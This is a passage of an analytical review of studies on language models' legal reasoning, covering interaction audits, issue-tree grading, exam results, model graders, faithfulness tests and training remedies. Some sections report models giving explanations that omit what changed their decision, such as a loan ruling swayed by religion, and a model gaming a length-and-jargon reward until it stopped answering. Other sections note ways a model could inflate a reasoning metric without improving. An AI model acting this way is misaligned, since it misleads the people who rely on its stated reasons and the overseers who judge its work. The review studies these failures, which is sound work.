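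BAI-Law predicted "robbery" every time, but the occupation also affected its score. "A judge" added 0.29 and "a policeman" added 0.11. Comparing only the verdicts would miss this bias, which could affect the outcome in a closer case.

Another example of occupation bias is weaker. SaulLM answered "larceny" when the defendant in a theft case was a lawyer and "theft" when he was a programmer. Larceny is the traditional name for one kind of theft, so the two answers hardly differ in outcome.

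### How low is 41.5%?

In the robbery case, SaulLM's reliable ratio was over 80% for every occupation, whether or not the model gave the right answer. In the two-attacker case, the ratio was half that, and the verdict was right. A high ratio therefore doesn't guarantee that irrelevant facts won't affect the verdict. Someone could have found this problem just by swapping the occupations and reading the answers, without calculating any interactions.

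The reliable ratio also depends on how many of the ten phrases the experts call relevant. If a model's score responded equally strongly to every phrase, the ratio in Andy's case would be 40%, because four of the ten phrases are relevant. Interactions between two phrases have a different baseline because the labelling rules treat AND and OR interactions differently. The third column below gives the range for interactions of one or two phrases.

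| Case | Relevant phrases | Ratio if labels made no difference | SaulLM | BAI-Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two attackers | 4 of 10 | 31–40% | 41.5% | 44.5% |
| One punch | 4 of 10 | 40–67% | 76.9% | 77.0% |
| Robbery | 3 of 10 | 30–53% | 81–84% | 79–87% |

Both models responded more to the relevant facts than to mood or occupation. In the two-attacker case, they did barely better than a model that ignored the labels. This result is stronger evidence than the headline figure for the audit's most serious criticism, that the models had trouble telling one man's acts from another's. The headline figure, "more than half", is hard to interpret without a similar baseline for each of the five collections.

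Small differences in the ratio mean little because the split between AND and OR interactions is not unique. The split also varied between models. In the punch case, SaulLM and BAI-Law had almost identical ratios, but SaulLM's 50 strongest interactions were 28 AND and 22 OR, while BAI-Law's were 12 AND and 38 OR.

### Guessing at the missing words

The matching theorem would hold for any set of scores, so Chen and colleagues rely more on sparsity. In their experiments, only about 0.5% of interactions, or roughly 10 of the 2,048 in a case, were at least 5% as strong as the strongest one.

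Even a list that short may mostly reflect guesswork. The AND interaction for "with a shovel" compares a version in which that is the only visible phrase with a version in which all ten are hidden. The first version still shows that Andy and Bob deceived Charlie and that each did something to him, Bob with a shovel. The question in the prompt is what crime Andy committed, which implies that he committed one. A sensible person would guess that there was a fight and that Andy probably assaulted Charlie too. The shovel is good evidence for that guess, but it stops mattering once the reader learns that Andy bit Charlie.

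Invented scores for "assault" show how the audit would treat such a reader.

| Visible phrases | Output score |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 |
| "with a shovel" | 0.9 |
| "bit" | 1.5 |
| Both | 1.5 |

Once the bite is visible, revealing the shovel doesn't change the score. The simplest description of these scores is an OR interaction of 0.9 between the two phrases and a further 0.6 for "bit". Half of the OR interaction counts as reliable, so the ratio is (0.45 + 0.6) ÷ 1.5 = 0.70. A model would therefore lose 30 points on this ratio even if the shovel had no effect on its score in the full case.

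This kind of guessing could account for more of the unreliable strength when there are ten phrases, and nobody knows how much of SaulLM's 58.5% it explains. Deleting Bob's sentence and asking about Andy again would be a cleaner test, because both versions would be ordinary English.

Chen and colleagues reply that hiding parts of an input is standard practice in explainable AI, and that other well-known methods also use short examples. This is a fair defence against the charge that their method is unusual, but those other methods face the same difficulty. Their claims have also become more careful. *Alignment Between the Decision-Making Logic of LLMs and Human Cognition* (2024), the first version of the study, stated that interactions "act as primitive decision-making logic". The published version claims only a partial guarantee.

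### Choosing and labelling the phrases

The experts assumed in their labels that Andy was not Bob's accomplice, but the text describes both men as "defendants" and states that they deceived Charlie together. A model that inferred a joint attack from this would be reading too much into thin evidence, not confusing Andy with Bob. The audit's results don't show which of these mistakes a model made.

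Chen and colleagues say that they avoided such disputes by having experts choose simple, uncontroversial cases. That probably works for the robbery, but it works less well for two men who quarrel with the same victim and attack him on the same morning, because a prosecutor would first investigate the relationship between the attackers. Stating that Andy and Bob had no plan to use violence would make the labels much less open to dispute. Stating instead that they did have such a plan would test whether the model responds to that fact, since a good model should then give Bob's acts more weight.

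The way a case is divided into phrases may also affect the reliable ratio. The researchers treated "with a shovel", "injuring" and "death" as separate phrases, so their effects of +0.93, +0.19 and −1.04 count as a total strength of 2.16. Treated as one phrase, they would have had a merged effect of +0.08, plus whatever the phrases do in combination. The reliable ratio might then have been much higher, with no change in the model. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, by Zheng, Deng and the audit's corresponding author, Quanshi Zhang, points out that earlier methods offer no theoretical guidance on how to group inputs, and that a group's importance can differ from the sum of its members'. Until there is an agreed way to divide a case, an auditor should try several.

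Chen and colleagues describe their paper as a warning, not a benchmark, and acknowledge that it doesn't cover every legal case or kind of flaw. One clear failure is enough to support a warning, and SaulLM's answers about the volunteer and the programmer show one. But one failure can't support a claim about more than half of all interaction strength, which needs the baselines and alternative groupings.

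### Has anyone checked?

A search found no independent replication of the audit. Other researchers have found support for the general idea that a few interactions explain most of a model's output, and *SPEX*, from a separate group, relies on this idea. None of this work tests the legal labels or the reliable ratio.

Access to the code is a bigger obstacle to repeating the audits than computing time. In the checklist attached to *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, the researchers promised in one answer to release the code on acceptance but wrote in another that their funding did not allow them to. According to the same version, running all 1,024 variants of a case through a model with 14 billion parameters takes 4 to 15 minutes on one A100, a common AI chip. At that rate, the runs for all 1,500 audits would take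 100 to 375 hours.

A replication could also test whether the flaws recur in other cases. Chen and colleagues argue that they could affect many cases, citing earlier work showing that strong interactions usually carry over from one input to another. If so, "with a shovel" should raise SaulLM's score for "assault" in many cases, including those where the defendant never touches the shovel.

### Larger models that reason first

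None of this evidence comes from a large model that reasons before it answers. The best models may not share SaulLM's weaknesses, since GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs of the car accident experiment. But that experiment had no second wrongdoer, so it doesn't show that they avoid those weaknesses.

The audit would be hard to repeat on a reasoning model, which writes a different chain of reasoning each time, so each of the 1,024 versions would need many runs to get a stable score. The researchers could instead keep one chain of reasoning fixed and hide phrases only in the case description. But if that reasoning states that Bob struck the fatal blow, the model would still have that information when the phrases are hidden. The scores would then mostly measure how much the final answer depends on the written reasoning.

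A coarser version would avoid both problems. Treating each man's acts as one block leaves only four versions of the case: both men's acts, Andy's alone, Bob's alone and neither. A researcher could write each version in normal sentences and collect 100 answers to each, 400 in total, without access to the model's probabilities. She should ask whether Andy committed a crime and, if so, which one, so that the model can answer "none" when the text describes only Bob's acts.

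## Do the reasons a model writes hold up as legal reasoning?

Chen, Huang and colleagues had each model name Andy's crime without giving reasons. People who ask a model about a case usually want reasons as well. Those reasons are unsound if they contain an error of law or fact, or omit a step that the law requires. They can also be unfaithful, which means that they leave out or misstate what led the model to its verdict.

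Suppose that Andy and Bob attacked Charlie independently, and a model sentences Andy for the bite.

| What the model writes | Charlie's death did not affect the sentence | Charlie's death made the sentence longer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relies only on the chase and the bite | Sound and faithful | Sound but unfaithful |
| Counts the death against Andy | Unsound and unfaithful | Unsound but faithful |

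If the model openly counts the death against Andy, his lawyer can point to the mistake and appeal. But if the death lengthened Andy's sentence and the model wrote only about the bite, the lawyer could check every line of the explanation and find nothing wrong. A careful reader can judge soundness from the text, but testing faithfulness requires at least one more version of the case.

### Marking the reasons issue by issue

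Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, created LEGIT, a collection of 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments. They had a language model turn each judgment into a tree. The claim and the court's order are at the top. The issues that the order depended on are below, each with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion. An issue can branch into narrower issues.

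In one case, the beneficiary of an accident policy sues the insurer after a man's death. The insurer has to pay if the death was an insured accident, meaning it was sudden, fortuitous and external. Whether it was external depends on whether the man choked or died of an existing medical condition.

The model being tested reads the facts and the claim, predicts the order and explains its prediction. Another model then compares the explanation with the tree and awards up to 10 points:

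- 5 points for the right order
- 2 points divided equally among the issues, for each one the explanation covers
- 3 points divided equally among the issues, for each one it covers and decides as the court did

Suppose the insurance case has four issues below the top level: whether the death was an insured accident, and whether it was sudden, fortuitous and external. A model that discusses all four but wrongly decides that the death was external will probably also get "insured accident" and the order wrong. It would then score 0 + 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. A model that guesses the right order and discusses nothing scores 5. The total is therefore a poor measure of reasoning without its component scores.

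GPT-4.1 had the highest average of the twelve models, at 5.71. In the insurance case, OpenAI's o3 made a mistake about causation that Lee and colleagues call a deduction error, concluding from a paramedic's report that the man had choked. EXAONE 3.5, a small Korean model, never listed the three conditions for an insured accident, which they call a decomposition error. Models generally missed more issues further down the tree, but among the issues they covered, they made more mistakes near the top, where a conclusion depends on everything below it.

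Lee and colleagues also trained a small model with its LEGIT score as the reward. The model got more orders right but discussed fewer issues, perhaps because it had learned to avoid subtle points that might undermine its conclusion. Giving the same model relevant statutes and precedents improved both coverage and correctness.

LEGIT leaves out criminal cases and claims in which judges have discretion over damages or shares of fault, so it has no cases like Andy's or Dana's. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier.

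### From the elements of a tort to the damages

*LexChain* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one that studied public opinion) covers the kind of case that LEGIT leaves out. It divides the reasoning in 1,000 Chinese tort judgments into three stages. The model first identifies the parties, the type of dispute and the relevant statutes. It then decides whether each defendant is liable, based on conduct, harm, causation and fault, and works out the total loss and each defendant's share. Finally, it summarises the judgment. GPT-4o marked the answers against the real judgments.

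The last column shows how DeepSeek-R1 did when the prompt led it through these stages.

| Score out of 100 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1, guided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plaintiffs | 97 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| Defendants | 87 | 89 | 89 | 93 |
| Type of dispute | 10 | 32 | 29 | 58 |
| Statutes | 10 | 12 | 12 | 44 |
| Liability and shares | 18 | 20 | 23 | 42 |
| Total damages | 20 | 20 | 21 | 38 |
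| Judgment | 19 | 24 | 28 | 43 |

With a plain prompt, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 did worst at naming the statutes, while GPT-4o did about equally badly at naming the statutes and identifying the type of dispute. Some of the low scores for type of dispute may be due to labelling, because the answer had to match the reference fully, and a model could understand a case but lose the point by describing it differently. Qwen-3-8B, a much smaller Chinese model, scored 31 for statutes with a plain prompt, three times GPT-4o's score.

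DeepSeek-R1's low scores for liability and damages are harder to attribute to a lack of guidance, because they remained low even with guidance. Total damages became its weakest step. GPT-4o did much worse on injuries to people providing labour than on traffic accidents.

Causation has no separate score, so a low liability score could mean that the model misunderstood who caused the harm, who was careless or how the court divided the blame. Xie and colleagues could distinguish these mistakes by scoring each of the four elements of liability.

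### From exam questions to written judgments

In a Polish study, models did much better on legal knowledge than on applying the law. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models had the same time limits as human candidates but could also search statutes and past rulings. They answered 50 multiple-choice questions and wrote a judgment in one case, which needed 50 points to pass. The official examiners and GPT-4o each marked the judgments.

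| Model | Multiple choice | Judgment, marked by examiners | Judgment, marked by GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish model) | 70% | 8 | 85 |

Claude's 40% score is misleading because Claude ran out of time after 30 questions, 20 of which it got right. Its judgment cited articles that do not exist. GPT-4.1's judgment looked genuine to the examiners at first, but on closer reading they found that the model had invented a legal problem and filled its reasoning with irrelevant case law.

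The examiners' scores differed most from GPT-4o's on the use of legal provisions, which was worth 30 points. The examiners gave all three models 0, and GPT-4o gave all three 28, even though it had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. GPT-4o's total scores for the best and worst judgments were also only 5 points apart, while the examiners' were 29 points apart.

The examiners knew that AI had written the judgments, which may have made them harsher, but citing a non-existent article is a mistake regardless of who wrote the judgment. The larger weakness is that the comparison is based on only one case and three judgments.

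Newer models have done much better on German law exams. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on exam problems that students must answer in a set order: state the rule, define its terms, apply each term to the facts and conclude. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 83% of the published exams it took, GPT-5.4 passed 78% and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76%. The models may have seen some of the published solutions in training, but each also passed at least 14 of 15 newly written problems, whose solutions they could not have seen. However, these problems were easier than a full state exam, and another model, GPT-5.4-mini, marked the answers.

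Following the right legal steps doesn't guarantee the right result. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students compared the model's reasons with the Court's. Even with a plain prompt, the model nearly always covered the four steps that the Court follows. When the prompt described those steps, the students' rating for thoroughness rose from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5. But correct predictions fell from 18 to 17, the same number the model would have got right by always predicting a violation.

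Raina and colleagues describe the reasoning as "structurally complete but substantively shallow", which seems harsh for a rating of 4.45. They rightly advise against using accuracy as a stand-in for the quality of reasoning, although a difference of one case can't show that the two are unrelated. In LEGIT, explanations that covered and correctly decided more issues were much more likely to end in the right order.

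### Can models mark legal reasoning?

Most of these results depend on marks given by a model, and even human examiners often disagree. Nagl and colleagues cite a study in which 23 people marked the same 15 German law exams. The average gap between the highest and lowest mark for an answer was about 6.5 points on a scale from 0 to 18.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave one Thai bar-exam answer 1, 7 and 8 points. The answer reached an acceptable conclusion but did not name the decisive section of the law. The examiner who gave it 1 point treated this as a failure, while at least one of the others accepted that the section was implicit in the reasoning. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave the answer between 5.5 and 6 points, close to the human average of 5.3, but no examiner gave a mark near that average. The models' similar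 marks did not reflect the examiners' disagreement about what a sound answer must contain.

Agreement between models and people varies widely. In the Korean study, two groups of lawyers agreed with each other at 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while the GPT and Gemini graders agreed with the lawyers at between 0.62 and 0.74. On German exams, the model's marks correlated with human marks at 0.76. Correlation can miss inflated marks, though, because a grader that gave every answer 30 points more than a human did would still have a perfect correlation. Nagl and colleagues also measured agreement beyond chance and report a kappa of 0.60, which leaves plenty of disagreement.

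*AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for generating appeal judgments, compared the marks a model gave with those of four legal experts on 50 cases. Agreement on the predicted outcome, which one might expect to be the easiest part to mark, was only 0.45 (kappa). That level is usually called "moderate", but *AppellateGen* reports it as substantial.

Subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct for these differences. The Korean grader was more lenient than the lawyers because it accepted legal concepts that were similar to the right ones but not the same. In the human-rights study, however, the model graders gave slightly lower marks for thoroughness than the students. The model graders were consistent with one another but agreed only weakly with the students, so adding more of them would not have solved the problem.

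Models seem to grade legal reasoning more reliably when the questions are narrow. Lee and colleagues found that models agreed with one another more when they marked each issue separately than when they gave one mark out of 10, even though they could consult the full judgment for the single mark. GPT-4o's results also fit this pattern. It did badly in Poland, where it had to award up to 30 points for the use of legal provisions. In *LexChain*, it compared specific answers with a reference, and reviewers accepted 95% of a sample of 300 ratings. That figure may be a little high because the reviewers saw each rating before deciding whether it was correct, which could have influenced them to agree.

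### When the reasons leave out what changed the answer

No grader can tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested faithfulness by changing one detail in an application for a job, a loan or a university place. They counted the detail as a hidden bias if it passed two tests:

- It shifted decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain.
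- The model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

To count as citing the detail, the model had to treat it as a consideration, even if only to dismiss it, and not merely repeat it.

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It called the same debt-to-income ratio insurmountable in the rejection and manageable in the approval, and did not mention religion in either decision. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

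The 12.4% probably exaggerates how much the model left out. The model gave only one answer to each version of an application, so some decisions would have changed by chance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 decisions changed. A net shift of 3.7 points accounts for 37 of them, and the other 63 could be random. A faithful model would have no reason to cite religion in those 63, but it should have cited religion in the other 37, and this model cited it in only about 12 of the 100. In many other combinations of model and trait, the models cited the trait openly.

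Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested faithfulness in legal tasks by changing the law instead of the facts. For example, they might ask whether a prison had violated a detainee's right to private life, then ask whether the same facts violated the ban on torture. They tested seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on about 30 cases per comparison. The prompt told the models to name the law they relied on. The models named the right law 67% to 100% of the time, but they changed their verdicts much less often when the law changed.

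| Task | Verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- |
| European human-rights cases and US Supreme Court cases | 30% to 77% |
| Confidentiality agreements | 43% to 50% |
| US precedents, with only the name of the case replaced | 0% to 22% |

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming a law is poor evidence that the verdict depends on it. These figures alone don't establish that, because a prison might violate both rights or neither, in which case the verdict should stay the same. Replacing the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" shouldn't usually change the verdict either, since the surrounding text may explain the law well enough. Some verdict changes were also noise, since rewording the question without changing its meaning altered 14% to 23% of the verdicts in the human-rights cases.

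The confidentiality agreements are a cleaner test. In 12 of the 30 cases, the right answer was "yes" for one contractual obligation and "no" for the other, so a model that applied both correctly would always change its answer. The models changed their answers in only 50% to 67% of these cases.

However, an honest model that makes ordinary mistakes would do about as well. If it answers each question correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, its answer changes when it gets both questions right or both wrong:

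Chance of a change = p² + (1 − p)²

The models were 58% to 77% accurate on the confidentiality agreements, which gives a chance of between 51% and 64%. This is very close to what Sadhu and colleagues observed. The models may have applied the law they named but done so incorrectly, which would make their reasons unsound but not unfaithful.

Sadhu and colleagues also decoded the models' internal states after each sentence to see when the verdict settled. It never settled before the model had named the law. This offers little reassurance, because the models usually named the law in their opening sentence, leaving hardly any chance for the verdict to settle earlier.

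Human judges don't set a high standard for faithfulness. In Spamann and Klöhn's war-crimes experiment, the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but not the defendant's character. Each judge decided the case only once, so the experiment can't show which judges the defendant's character swayed. A model can decide both versions of a case hundreds of times without remembering its earlier answers, so an individual model is much easier to test than an individual judge.

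### Testing a sound verdict on Andy

Suppose a model gives the following invented reasons for its verdict on Andy:

> Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him. Both acts were voluntary and deliberate. The bite caused a slight but more than trifling injury. Charlie was not using force, so Andy was not acting in self-defence. Bob freely struck the fatal blow, and Andy was not working with him, so the death does not count against Andy. Andy is guilty of assault occasioning actual bodily harm. The sentence is 14 months.

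The model has covered every element and kept the two attackers apart. To find out whether Bob's act affected the sentence anyway, a researcher could do the following:

1. Add a sentence stating that Andy and Bob had no plan to use violence and did not help each other, so that the death is legally irrelevant to Andy.
2. Write a second version in which Bob's blow misses and Charlie survives, leaving Andy's acts and Charlie's bite injury unchanged.
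3. Give each version to the model 200 times, in a fresh conversation each time.
4. Compare the charges and sentences, and record what the reasons say about Bob's blow.

The results might look like this:

| | Bob kills Charlie | Bob misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convictions for actual bodily harm | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Average sentence | 14 months | 9 months |
| Reasons that count Bob's blow against Andy | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

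If the sentences in each version had a standard deviation of 6 months, the standard error of the difference would be 6 × √(2 ÷ 200) = 0.6 months, so a gap of 5 months is far too large to be due to chance. Charlie's death made Andy's sentence longer on average, but nothing in the model's reasons showed this. Comparing only the charges would have missed the effect.

Arcuschin and colleagues' definition would also miss it, because the model mentioned the death to dismiss it, and their definition counts that as citing it. Counting a dismissal as a citation may be sensible for loan applications, but in Andy's case the dismissal is the false part of the explanation. A legal test should record separately whether a fact is counted against the defendant, set aside or ignored in the reasons.

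The researcher should also compare how the reasons describe the bite. A model might call it "savage" when Charlie dies and "minor" when he survives, much as Claude described the same debts in two ways. She could delete every mention of Bob and of Charlie's death from the reasons, mix the two sets and ask lawyers to rate how serious the bite sounds. If they rated it as more serious in the reasons from the version where Charlie died, his death had affected the model's account of what Andy did.

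## What would bring a model's reasoning into line with legal norms?

Suppose a developer learns that Charlie's death adds five months to the sentence her model gives Andy, although Andy and Bob acted independently. She can't fix this by teaching the model to ignore deaths, because the verdict on Bob depends on the same death. She first has to state in testable terms what the model should do. Each row below changes Andy's case in one way. Except in the complicity row, the facts state that the two men had no plan to use violence and did not help each other.

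| Condition | Change to the case | What should happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore irrelevant facts | Andy is a programmer, not a lawyer | Same charge and sentence |
| Respond to material facts | Andy bit Charlie in self-defence | No conviction for the bite |
| Tie each act to its actor | Andy and Bob swap roles | Their verdicts swap too |
| Tie each harm to a legally sufficient cause | Bob misses, and Charlie dies when the bite becomes infected | The death can count against Andy |
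| Apply complicity only where its conditions are met | Messages show that the two men agreed to kill Charlie | The death counts against Andy |
| Give reasons that match the decision | Any of the above | If the answer changes, the reasons identify the fact that changed it |

The model has to meet all six conditions in the same case. If it met each one 90% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would meet all six only 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

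### Removing misleading signals

Early attempts at a remedy used small models trained for a single legal task. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that their model partly relied on paragraph numbers to predict violations. When they removed the numbers from the test cases, its score fell by nearly 30 points, to 51. The numbers helped because the dataset labelled inadmissible complaints as "no violation", and the facts in those documents began at a lower paragraph number. The facts also opened with a sentence about who represented the applicant, and adding the word "represented" to another case could flip the model's prediction.

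Santosh and colleagues had a legal expert pick out the misleading words from a list of the most predictive ones. They then used adversarial training, in which one part of the network turns the text into an internal representation, a second uses it to predict the outcome, and a third uses it to predict a misleading signal, such as which country the applicant had sued. The training adjusts the representation to make the second part's predictions more accurate and the third's less accurate.

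The gains were small. On the task of predicting which rights a state had violated, 46% of the paragraphs the model relied on most were ones an expert had marked as relevant, up from 40%. Choosing paragraphs at random would have scored 37%. The accuracy of the predictions hardly changed.

This method suits facts that are never relevant, such as the length of a document. It would not work for Charlie's death, because a model would need to represent the death to judge Bob.

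Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge is Power*, tried to add causal structure instead. They used a program to extract statements of who did what to whom, and weakened the model's attention between words that these statements did not connect. On the same human-rights task, its score rose from 72.3 to 73.8. They also say their methods made predictions at least 14% more robust, but their table shows that the original model already kept the same answer after 99.66% of single-word changes, which left almost no room for improvement. The new model did so after 99.75%.

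In this method, "causal information" means clear statements of who did what, not causation in the legal sense. "Bob hit Charlie with a shovel" is such a statement, so the model would still pay attention to it when judging Andy.

### Training on better cases

Chen, Huang and colleagues suggest several ways to use their audit of Andy's case in training models. A search found no model trained in these ways, so there are no results to judge them by.

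Their most promising idea is to write counterfactual cases that target a model's weaknesses. Bob's blow could kill Charlie in half of the new cases and miss in the other half, while the correct verdict and sentence for Andy stayed the same. Charlie's death would then not help the model predict what happens to Andy. The training set would also need questions about Bob, or the model might learn to ignore deaths. The order in which the two men are named would have to vary as well, since a model could otherwise learn that the first man named always committed the lesser crime.

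Another suggestion is to give extra weight in training to cases that a model gets right with a low reliable ratio, which is the share of the influences on its verdict that experts accept as legally proper. This seems less likely to work, because ordinary training makes the correct verdict more probable but doesn't control which phrases the model relies on. The shovel already raised SaulLM's score for "assault", so the model could reduce its training error by relying on the shovel even more.

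Chen, Huang and colleagues also propose training two models together and penalising differences between their interactions, on the theory that reliable patterns are usually shared between models. But this training would not correct a mistake that both models make, such as lowering the score because of Charlie's death, which both SaulLM and BAI-Law did.

### Rewarding better reasoning

Reinforcement learning gives a developer more control over what a model learns. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The hard part is writing a program whose scores measure legal reasoning.

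Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, built one for Chinese criminal cases. They first trained models on examples, written by a stronger model, that go through the facts, the articles of law, the charge and the sentence in order. They then rewarded correct answers, the presence of all four steps and consistency between the steps. The reward for naming articles is:

(correct articles named ÷ all articles named) × (correct articles named ÷ all correct articles)

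If the right answer for Andy is Article 234 on intentional injury, and the model's answer also includes Article 232 on intentional homicide, it scores ½ × 1 = 0.5. This score directly penalizes the model for attributing Bob's crime to Andy, provided that the training data has a separate answer for each defendant.

The consistency scores are cruder. A simple statistical program checks whether the articles fit the facts by estimating how likely each article is, given all the facts of the case. A fatal blow with a shovel would therefore support a homicide article regardless of who held the shovel. The check on sentences gives the most points to a typical sentence for the charge, so an unusual sentence scores lower even if it is justified. Another part of the reward is higher the closer the model's sentence is to the one the court gave, even if bias influenced the court.

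Kang and colleagues report that training with their rewards improved both predictions and reasoning on three Chinese benchmarks, compared with standard methods. They describe the rewards as proxies that don't fully capture legal reasoning. In a blind study of 800 cases, the proxies' correlation with three legal experts' ratings was between 0.64 and 0.72. Correlations of this size leave room for a model to raise its score in ways the experts would reject.

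Sahoo and Shenk (2026) showed in *Better Call Reward* that training a model with a reward can fail badly. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward based only on citations, legal jargon and length, then tested it on 320 yes-or-no legal questions.

| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |
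| Gave a properly formatted answer | 90% | 11% |
| Correct, all questions | 50% | 7% |
| Correct, when it answered | 56% | 66% |

The model had a limit of 256 tokens and had to put its answer on the last line. Longer responses earned more, so it used all the tokens and usually ran out of space before answering. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether it would have committed to an answer with more room. The last row rests on only about 35 answers, so it is weak evidence that the model could still reason as well as before.

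Any sensible reward takes correctness into account, but many also depend partly on form, including the one that Kang and colleagues use to encourage all four steps. Their reward at least stops increasing with length once a step is long enough.

Other projects have tried different ways to reward substance. In *Unilaw-R1* (2025), a small language model scores the legal validity of another model's reasoning. That looks like a weak safeguard, because GPT-4o gave nearly full marks to Polish judgments in which the examiners found serious errors of law. *LegalΔ* (2025) bases part of its reward on how much information the written reasoning adds, but a persuasive argument can also make a model more certain of a wrong verdict.

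*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a reward that is harder to game. A model translates law into formal rules, and a program checks the translation with tests drawn from legal commentary and worked examples. This could improve the rules but would not stop a model from misreading the facts of a case.

Chen, Huang and colleagues suggest adding the reliable ratio to the reward. A model could raise this ratio without reasoning any better, because it measures proper effects only as a share of all effects. SaulLM's ratio in Andy's case was 41.5%. If the model doubled every proper effect and left the improper ones unchanged, the ratio would rise to 0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 0.585) = 59%, but Bob's acts would affect the score as much as before. The model could also exploit the labelling rules, for example by reacting to "morning" only when "bit" is visible too.

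There is also a practical obstacle. Reinforcement learning often compares several answers to the same question. If a model names the charge without reasoning first, every answer of "assault" has the same reliable ratio, so the ratio can't be used to rank them. Answers with written reasoning could have different ratios, but the developer would have to calculate each one. Sahoo and Shenk's run scored about 15,000 answers in 4.2 hours. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which uses interactions to study fine-tuning, reports that calculating them takes an average of 30 to 50 seconds per example. At that rate, calculating interactions for every answer in Sahoo and Shenk's run would add 125 to 208 hours.

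A simpler method would be to reward correct verdicts on both men across the counterfactual cases and subtract points whenever a change in Bob's acts changes Andy's sentence. The developer should keep some kinds of case out of training to test whether the model has learned the rule or only the examples.

### Letting a solver apply the rule

A developer could also take the final legal step away from the language model. LexGuard, the system that Chen, Cai and colleagues built around GPT-5.2, does this with Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. It works as follows:

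1. A language model translates articles of Chinese criminal law into formal conditions. The system checks them for contradictions and tests them on known cases.
2. For each new case, one copy of GPT-5.2 acts for the prosecution and another for the defence. Each extracts facts and proposes articles.
3. The model turns the facts into fixed fields, such as "intent: intentional".
4. Z3 checks the fields against each article's conditions and rejects articles that don't apply. If the facts conflict, it identifies the conflict and the model tries again.
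5. Z3 works out the range of sentences that the remaining articles allow.

This is a promising design for Andy's case because a formal rule can require an act, an actor and a result to belong together. The rule has to be right, though. The general template that Chen, Cai and colleagues published has two separate conditions, one for the result and one for causation:

- The case contains a result of the required kind.
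- Some act of the defendant caused some result.

For a homicide charge against Andy, Charlie's death could meet the first condition and the slight injury from the bite could meet the second. Andy would then meet both conditions without having caused the death, unless the model had already left Bob's results out of Andy's file. The rule should require that some act of the defendant caused a result of the required kind. The mistake is easy to fix, since a worked example in the same paper links the two conditions correctly, but it shows that formal rules need legal review too.

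The table compares LexGuard with GPT-5.2 alone. The scores for articles are F1. LeCaRDv2 and LEEC are collections of Chinese cases, and each defendant in LEEC is scored separately.

| | GPT-5.2 | LexGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles defining the offence, LeCaRDv2 | 75.5% | 79.0% |
| Articles defining the offence, LEEC | 76.5% | 78.1% |
| General articles, such as those on surrender, LeCaRDv2 | 31.1% | 39.1% |
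| General articles, LEEC | 39.1% | 45.5% |
| Typical sentencing error, LeCaRDv2 | 14.5 months | 12.7 months |
| Typical sentencing error, LEEC | 28.5 months | 23.0 months |
| Exactly right choice among similar articles | 59% | 89% |

Most of these gains are modest, and the largest, for similar articles, is the least certain. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 391 cases for GPT-5.2 but only 62 for LexGuard, so the two may not have been tested on the same cases.

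LexGuard's advantage after material changes (77% exactly right, against 69% for GPT-5.2 alone) may also be smaller than it looks. In the breakdown by type of change, LexGuard returned no usable result for about 12% of cases, and the averages leave those cases out. Counting them as wrong would lower LexGuard's score from 77% to about 68%. Chen, Cai and colleagues don't report a failure rate for GPT-5.2 alone, so a fair comparison isn't possible.

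The solver seems to matter. When Chen, Cai and colleagues removed it and kept the rest of the system, the score for articles defining the offence fell from 79% to 61%. GPT-5.2 alone scored 70% in that experiment, so the extra agents lowered the score when there was no solver to reject their bad suggestions.

A solver can't check whether the facts it receives are true, as the paper's own demonstration shows. A man sold two grams of methamphetamine. The case description mentions earlier administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment, and says that he was arrested and confessed. The model recorded that he had served an earlier criminal sentence, was a repeat offender and had surrendered voluntarily, none of which is in the description. From those inputs, Z3 validly concluded that he should receive a heavier punishment for reoffending and could receive a lighter one for surrendering.

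Some of the instructions make such errors more likely. One prompt instructs the model to choose "the most reasonable default" when information is missing, but a criminal court should treat a missing element as unproven. A prompt for the defence agent instructs it to support the prosecution, presumably by mistake.

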